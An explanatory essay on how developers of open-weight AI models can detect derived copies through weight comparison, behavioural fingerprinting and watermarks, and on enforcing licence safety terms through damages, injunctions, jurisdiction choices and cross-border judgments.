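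Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports only that weights are "statistically consistent" with derivation from another model. Their caution comes partly from a dispute in July 2025, when an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between measurements of Huawei's Pangu model and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Huawei denied copying. People argued about the number for days until someone showed that unrelated models typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7. A strong match would help a developer considerably in a civil court, which needs to find only that copying is more likely than not. The developer should still bring an expert who can explain how unrelated models typically score.

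### Questioning a model through its service

A company that runs a modified model behind a website doesn't publish the weights, so the developer has to identify the model from its answers. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) asked 94 models for one-word answers to prompts such as naming a bird, a smell or a villain, and recorded how often each model gave each answer. Forty new answers were enough to identify the exact model 92.5 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent by guessing. Hidden instructions that gave the model a persona lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 percentage points.

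Parikh then audited 96 services that claimed to run particular open models, at a total cost of $7.20. All but four matched the claim. One service that advertised Llama 4 Maverick answered like Google's Gemma 4, identified itself as Gemma 4 in two of three tests, and billed for exactly the amounts of text that Gemma 4 would produce. The company insisted it was running Llama, but the service disappeared from the marketplace within a week of Parikh's report.

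The method always picks the closest match among the models it knows, so it can mislead when the true source isn't one of them. Parikh also found that Writer's Palmyra X5 model answers very much like one of the Qwen models, but warned that this doesn't prove one derives from the other. A developer can get more specific evidence by modifying the model before release so that only it and its descendants give a particular odd reply to secret prompts. *FPEdit* (2025) reports no false positives with such prompts, though they worked less often after researchers merged the marked model with an unmarked one.

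### Recognising a model from its text

Sometimes the developer's only evidence of a breach is the model's output, such as a set of phishing emails. A watermark slightly raises the probability of certain words, so a detector can find the pattern in a long enough text. Companies that host a model can add the pattern while the model writes, but someone who downloads the weights can skip that step. *OpenMarkX* (2025) and similar projects therefore train the pattern into the weights.

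These marks work well on an unmodified model. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports detecting 92.5 percent of marked texts from 300 tokens, with a target of flagging at most 1 percent of unmarked texts. Fine-tuning does much more damage than compression. In *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026) tested one method on a Llama and a Mistral model. After compression or the removal of 30 percent of the weights, the detector identified 85.6 to 94.8 percent of marked texts. After 500 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, it identified 28.8 percent from one model and 11.6 percent from the other. It flagged none of the 500 unmarked texts tested per model. OpenMarkX, which is designed to make the mark more durable, detected 70 percent after 300 steps and 37 percent after 1,500, but with a looser limit of 5 percent on false alarms.

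Even a 1 percent false alarm rate is a problem when a developer searches widely. If the developer scans 100,000 texts, of which 1,000 came from its model, a detector with the WoE error rates would flag 925 of those 1,000 and 990 of the others, so more than half of the flagged texts would be false alarms. The detector is much more useful when the developer already has a suspect and can test many long texts from that source.

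Writing style is worse evidence, because a developer that relied on it could easily sue over text that its own model never wrote. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) used leading models as detectors, and one, Claude Fable 5.2, attributed nearly every text by the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude. US agencies have reported that Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, trained it on Claude's output, which may explain the resemblance.

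### How the Cursor and Rakuten episodes came to light

In two cases in March 2026, outsiders exposed a model's origin without using any of these methods. Both concerned credit rather than safety, but they show how a suspected breach becomes public.

Cursor, an American company that makes an AI coding tool, launched its Composer 2 model without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5. Within hours, a developer who routed the tool's traffic through his own computer saw a model name containing "kimi-k2p5", according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, and soon blocked it again. An executive confirmed the connection the same day. A co-founder called the omission a mistake, and Cursor promised to name the base model next time. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains why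 Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 over DeepSeek V3.2 and another Chinese model.

It is less clear whether Cursor broke a licence. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025, it added a clause to the MIT licence requiring any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display the name "Kimi K2" (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Kimi K2.5 also came under a modified MIT licence. Cursor had announced annualised revenue of over $1 billion in November 2025, or about $83 million a month, so it was probably well over the revenue limit. But Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described its access through the hosting company Fireworks AI as "part of an authorized commercial partnership" (Willison, 2026). A separate agreement may have replaced the public licence, and Moonshot, the only party that could have complained, chose not to.

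On 17 March the Japanese company Rakuten (2026) announced Rakuten AI 3.0, a model developed with government support, and released it under Apache 2.0. Rakuten credited "the best from the open source community" but didn't name DeepSeek. The Taiwanese news site KOCPC reports in *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026) that users found within a day that the model's configuration file identified it as "deepseek_v3". It also reports that Rakuten had left out DeepSeek's MIT licence, which requires people to keep the copyright notice, and that after criticism Rakuten added a file acknowledging DeepSeek.

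Rakuten's pages support part of this account. The model card lists 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time, the same as DeepSeek V3, and *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, the card for a compressed version, describes the design as "DeepSeek-V3 architecture". This doesn't prove that Rakuten used DeepSeek's weights, since a company can train a published design from scratch, but comparing the two models' weights could show whether it did. The version of V3 also matters. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 with use restrictions that re-uploaders had to pass on, and moved to the MIT licence with an updated version in March 2025, as SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license* (2025) reports. If Rakuten started from the older version, it dropped these safety terms as well as a copyright notice. No public source seems to establish which version it used.

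Public pressure got an admission from Cursor within hours and, if KOCPC is right, a corrected notice from Rakuten within days. A lawsuit would have taken months to do the same. But both companies had customers and reputations to protect and little to lose by making the correction. Someone who sells a model for cyberattacks has no such reason to respond, and publicity might bring in customers.

### What a court would award when the model was free

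Suppose a small software company in Oregon accepts the Californian developer's terms, downloads the model for free, removes its refusals and publishes the modified version. The developer's engineers, paid $100 an hour, spend 80 hours finding copies and writing to hosting sites. A stranger then uses one of the copies to attack a hospital, which loses $5 million.

Damages for breach of contract are meant to put the claimant where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. The developer lost no sale, because it charged nothing. It can claim $8,000 for its engineers' time, though the company will argue that some of that work was preparation for the lawsuit. The $5 million is the hospital's loss, so the developer can't claim it unless it had to compensate the hospital. If the developer proved no loss, a California court could award a token sum such as one dollar. In the United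 States, each side normally pays its own lawyers, who would cost far more than $8,000.

A developer can prove a larger loss if it also sells the model on other terms. In *Artifex v. Hancom* (2017), Artifex offered its software free under the GNU General Public License or for a fee under a commercial licence. Hancom, a Korean company, used the software without following either licence, and a federal court in California let Artifex argue that its loss was the unpaid fee. A developer that also sold licences without the safeguards term could make the same argument, but selling them would weaken its answer to a preemption defence.

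The developer could also ask for the Oregon company's profits. In exceptional cases, American courts award these when someone deliberately breaks a contract and ordinary damages are inadequate, but a company that gives the altered model away has no profits to hand over.

### Whether an agreed sum would stand

Because the loss is hard to prove, the developer might set a sum in the licence that the licensee must pay for a breach. Courts enforce such a sum if it is a fair estimate of the loss, but not if it is a penalty. Under section 1671 of California's Civil Code, an agreed sum in a contract between businesses is valid unless the party challenging it shows that it was unreasonable when the parties made the contract. In *Ridgley v. Topa Thrift & Loan* (1998), the state's Supreme Court required the sum to bear a reasonable relationship to the range of harm the parties could have anticipated.

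A clause setting damages at $1 million for any breach would almost certainly fail. The sum is more than a hundred times the developer's provable loss in the example, and it would be the same for a missing label as for a published attack tool. The developer would do better to base the sum on its own expected costs. If it expects to track down 30 copies of an altered model, at five hours each and $100 an hour, it could set damages at $15,000, apply them only to publishing a version without safeguards, and include the calculation in the licence. A court would probably enforce that clause, and the developer would no longer have to prove the hours it actually spent.

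But $15,000 wouldn't deter a company that expects to earn more from the altered model. The developer can't raise the figure to reflect the danger to hospitals, because under California law the figure depends on the developer's own loss.

English law is more generous here. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), a driver overstayed a two-hour limit in a free car park by almost an hour and had to pay £85. The operator had lost nothing, but the UK Supreme Court upheld the charge because the operator had a legitimate interest in discouraging people from overstaying and the sum was not out of all proportion to that interest. The developer of a free model could similarly argue that preventing misuse protects its reputation and its relations with regulators, which might justify a sum well above $15,000.

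Chinese law is less helpful to the developer because a court can reduce an agreed sum that is much higher than the actual loss. The Supreme People's Court generally treats anything more than 30 percent above the loss as excessive. On a loss of $8,000, that would leave the developer with about $10,400.

### Injunctions and termination

An injunction suits most safety terms better than damages. A Californian court grants one when damages would be inadequate, and the developer can help show this by proving that its loss is hard to measure. The court could order the Oregon company to take down the altered model, identify the people it supplied directly, and stop publishing new versions. A company that disobeys faces fines for contempt of court. California also allows an injunction when the contract sets an agreed sum for breach, so the developer can ask for both.

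The developer can ask for a preliminary injunction within days of discovering the breach, but it must show that it will probably win and will suffer harm that money can't repair. The defendant will reply that the danger is to other people and that copies are already on a dozen sites. An order normally binds only the defendant and people who knowingly help it disobey, so a stranger with a copy can keep using and sharing it. The developer can show the order to hosting sites, which may remove copies voluntarily.

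A licensor can terminate a licence without going to court. Under Meta's Llama licences, for example, Meta may end the agreement if a user breaches it, and the user must then delete the model. If Meta has no copyright in the weights, however, and the user keeps the model, Meta is left with a claim for breach of the promise to delete it.

Termination can even make matters worse, because it generally ends each side's remaining duties under the contract. The Llama licences list the clauses that survive termination, such as the limits on Meta's liability, but the use restrictions aren't among them. A developer should state that the weapons term continues for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Termination has more effect when the user still wants something from the developer, such as updates, paid support or permission to use the model's name.

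### The record of lawsuits

No developer appears to have sued over a safety term in an open-weight licence as of early December 2026. Henderson and Lemley also found no such lawsuits in 2025.

Several suits have come close to testing a model licence. Microsoft's case against the group that sold access to its AI services concerned stolen credentials and a hosted model. In June 2025 Meta sued a Hong Kong company to stop it advertising apps that make fake nude images, but Meta was enforcing its advertising rules, not a model licence. The Software Freedom Conservancy's case against Vizio concerns source code. Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek appears to have sued over the episodes of March 2026.

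The reason may be that, as in the Oregon example, a developer that might recover $8,000 would need a strong motive to spend many times that on a case that might also establish that its licence is unenforceable. A suit for an injunction against a large company that openly sells an altered model would be a better first case, because the evidence would be public and the defendant would have something to lose.

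### Whose law and whose courts

If the user is abroad, the developer needs to know which country's law governs the licence and which courts can hear the case. These are separate questions, and a French court can apply Californian law if it has to. Most large developers choose their home for both:

- Meta's Llama licences choose Californian law and give California's courts exclusive jurisdiction.
- The research licence of Mistral, a French developer, chooses French law and the courts of Paris.
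- DeepSeek's original licence for V3 chooses Chinese law and the courts of the company's home city, Hangzhou.
- Tencent's licences for its Hunyuan models choose the law and courts of Hong Kong.

The RAIL licence that came with Stable Diffusion in 2022 chose neither, which leaves a court to apply its own rules.

US courts usually enforce clauses that specify where disputes must be heard, even in standard forms. In *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld one printed on a passenger's ticket. EU law protects consumers more. A developer that directs its business at French consumers must generally sue them in France, and they keep the protection of French consumer law whatever law the licence names. A clause doesn't bind someone who got the weights second-hand and never accepted the licence, so a developer suing that person would need another basis for the court's jurisdiction.

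Developers should think about enforcement before choosing their home courts. If the Californian developer wants to stop a company in Lyon from publishing an altered model, an order from a French court would be much more useful than one from San Francisco. A clause giving Californian courts exclusive jurisdiction could prevent the developer from seeking a French order. The licence could instead allow the developer to seek urgent orders wherever the user is based.

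### Licences that exclude whole territories

Some developers avoid foreign law by refusing to license their models in certain places. Tencent's Hunyuan licences don't apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea, and they forbid use of the models or their output there. Meta's exclusion for the multimodal Llama 4 models is narrower.

These exclusions may help a developer show regulators that it didn't offer the model in a place, but they can also weaken its safety terms. Someone in Seoul who gets a Hunyuan model from a friend has no licence from Tencent, and doesn't need one if copyright doesn't protect the weights. Tencent's bans on harmful use are in a licence that by its own terms doesn't apply in South Korea. Tencent would have a better claim against someone who accepted the licence elsewhere and then took the model to Seoul, because that person promised not to.

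### Court judgments and arbitration awards

A court can seize property only in its own territory. To collect from a defendant abroad, the developer must persuade a court there to enforce the judgment. Two Hague conventions make this easier between countries that have joined them.

The 2005 Hague Convention on Choice of Court Agreements applies when both sides have agreed that one country's courts will have exclusive jurisdiction. Those courts must hear the case, courts in other member countries must normally decline it, and all members must enforce the judgment, with limited exceptions. The convention doesn't cover agreements involving consumers. Members include the EU, the United Kingdom, Mexico, Singapore, Switzerland and Ukraine. The United States signed it in 2009 and China in 2017, but neither appears to have ratified it.

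The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention covers many judgments from cases with no such agreement, provided that the dispute had one of the connections it lists to the court's country, such as the defendant living there. Its members include the EU except Denmark, the United Kingdom, Ukraine and Uruguay. The United States has signed but apparently not ratified it, and China has not signed. The convention excludes intellectual property, so a developer relying on it should sue for breach of contract, not copyright infringement. Both conventions let a court refuse to enforce damages beyond actual loss, which could affect an agreed sum set mainly to deter breaches.

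Mistral could therefore enforce a Paris judgment against a company in London under the 2005 convention. The Californian developer can't use either convention and depends on each country's own rules, which are often adequate for ordinary damages. In 1992 Germany's Federal Court of Justice enforced about $350,000 of a Californian judgment but refused to enforce the other $400,000, which was punitive damages.

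Arbitration awards are much easier to enforce abroad than court judgments. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries, including the United States, China and every EU member, must enforce an award made in another member country unless one of a few exceptions applies. A court can refuse if the parties had no valid arbitration agreement, if the defendant had no proper notice, or if enforcement would violate the country's public policy, but not because it thinks the arbitrator misread the licence.

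Arbitration still depends on consent, so the developer must prove that the user clicked to accept the terms, as it would in court, and can't force a second-hand user to take part. Arbitration is also expensive for small claims. The International Chamber of Commerce has charged $5,000 just to file a case, a third of the agreed sum in the Oregon example. Awards are usually confidential, so winning one would do little to show other users that the terms are binding.

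### A Californian claim against a company in China

Suppose a company in Shenzhen accepts the developer's terms, removes the model's safeguards and sells the result as a hacking assistant. Under the licence, California law applies and California courts hear disputes. The developer has records of the company clicking to accept the terms, and a test shows that the published weights closely match the developer's own.

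The developer must first deliver the court papers. China belongs to the Hague Service Convention but objects to service by post, so the papers must go through the Chinese authorities, which can take many months. In *Rockefeller v. SinoType* (2020), the California Supreme Court let a business rely on a contract in which a Chinese company had agreed to receive notice by courier. A similar clause would speed up the Californian case, but a Chinese court might later decide that the defendant never received a lawful summons.

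The developer may want the company's logs to prove who used the assistant and for what, but China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars companies from giving data stored in China to a foreign court without official permission. The developer should therefore base its case on the published model, which anyone can test.

If the company ignores the lawsuit, the court can enter a default judgment. The developer can then ask a Chinese court to enforce it. Chinese courts enforce foreign judgments under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity. In 2009 a federal court in California enforced a Chinese judgment over a helicopter crash, and in 2017 a court in Wuhan cited that case when it enforced a judgment from Los Angeles. In 2022 China's Supreme People's Court published guidance that made reciprocity easier to prove. However, the guidance excludes judgments on intellectual property and unfair competition,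 and it lets courts refuse to enforce damages that clearly exceed the actual loss. An American injunction would be much harder to enforce in China than an order to pay money.

Arbitration in Hong Kong would probably have served the developer better. Mainland courts enforce Hong Kong awards under an arrangement modelled on the New York Convention, and since 2019 they can also freeze a company's assets while a Hong Kong arbitration is under way. A lower mainland court must get approval from higher courts before it refuses to enforce an award. None of this would help much against a company that built the tool for the Chinese army, because a court could decide that enforcing an American ban on military use was against the public interest.

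The developer may recover more by pursuing assets outside China. A California judgment can be enforced against the company's American bank accounts and against money that American customers owe it. If the company has neither, the developer has to compare the cost of proceedings in two countries with a claim that may be worth $15,000. Trade secret, export and hacking laws reach further abroad, but they don't cover someone who only removes safeguards from published weights.

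### A claim against an anonymous user

Now suppose the altered model appears on a hosting site under a made-up name. The developer can sue an unnamed defendant in California and ask the court for a subpoena ordering the site to disclose what it knows about the account. Section 512(h) of the US Copyright Act lets a copyright owner get a similar subpoena without suing, but the developer would have to claim a copyright it probably doesn't have.

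The site can warn the user, who may anonymously ask the court to block the subpoena. In *Krinsky v. Doe 6* (2008), a California appeals court required a company officer to produce evidence supporting her claim before she could identify the person who had posted insults about her. That case was about speech, but a court might apply the same test to someone who publishes weights. The developer would then need evidence that this user accepted the licence, which is difficult to get when it doesn't know who he is. If it had given each downloader a slightly different copy, the model he published might show which account it came from.

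If the court allows the subpoena, the site will probably provide an email address and the IP addresses from which the user logged in. A second subpoena, to the internet provider, may produce a name. The search can easily fail if the user connected through a privacy service that keeps no records or through a provider in a country that ignores American subpoenas. Even if the developer identifies the user, that person may have downloaded the model from somebody else and never agreed to any terms.
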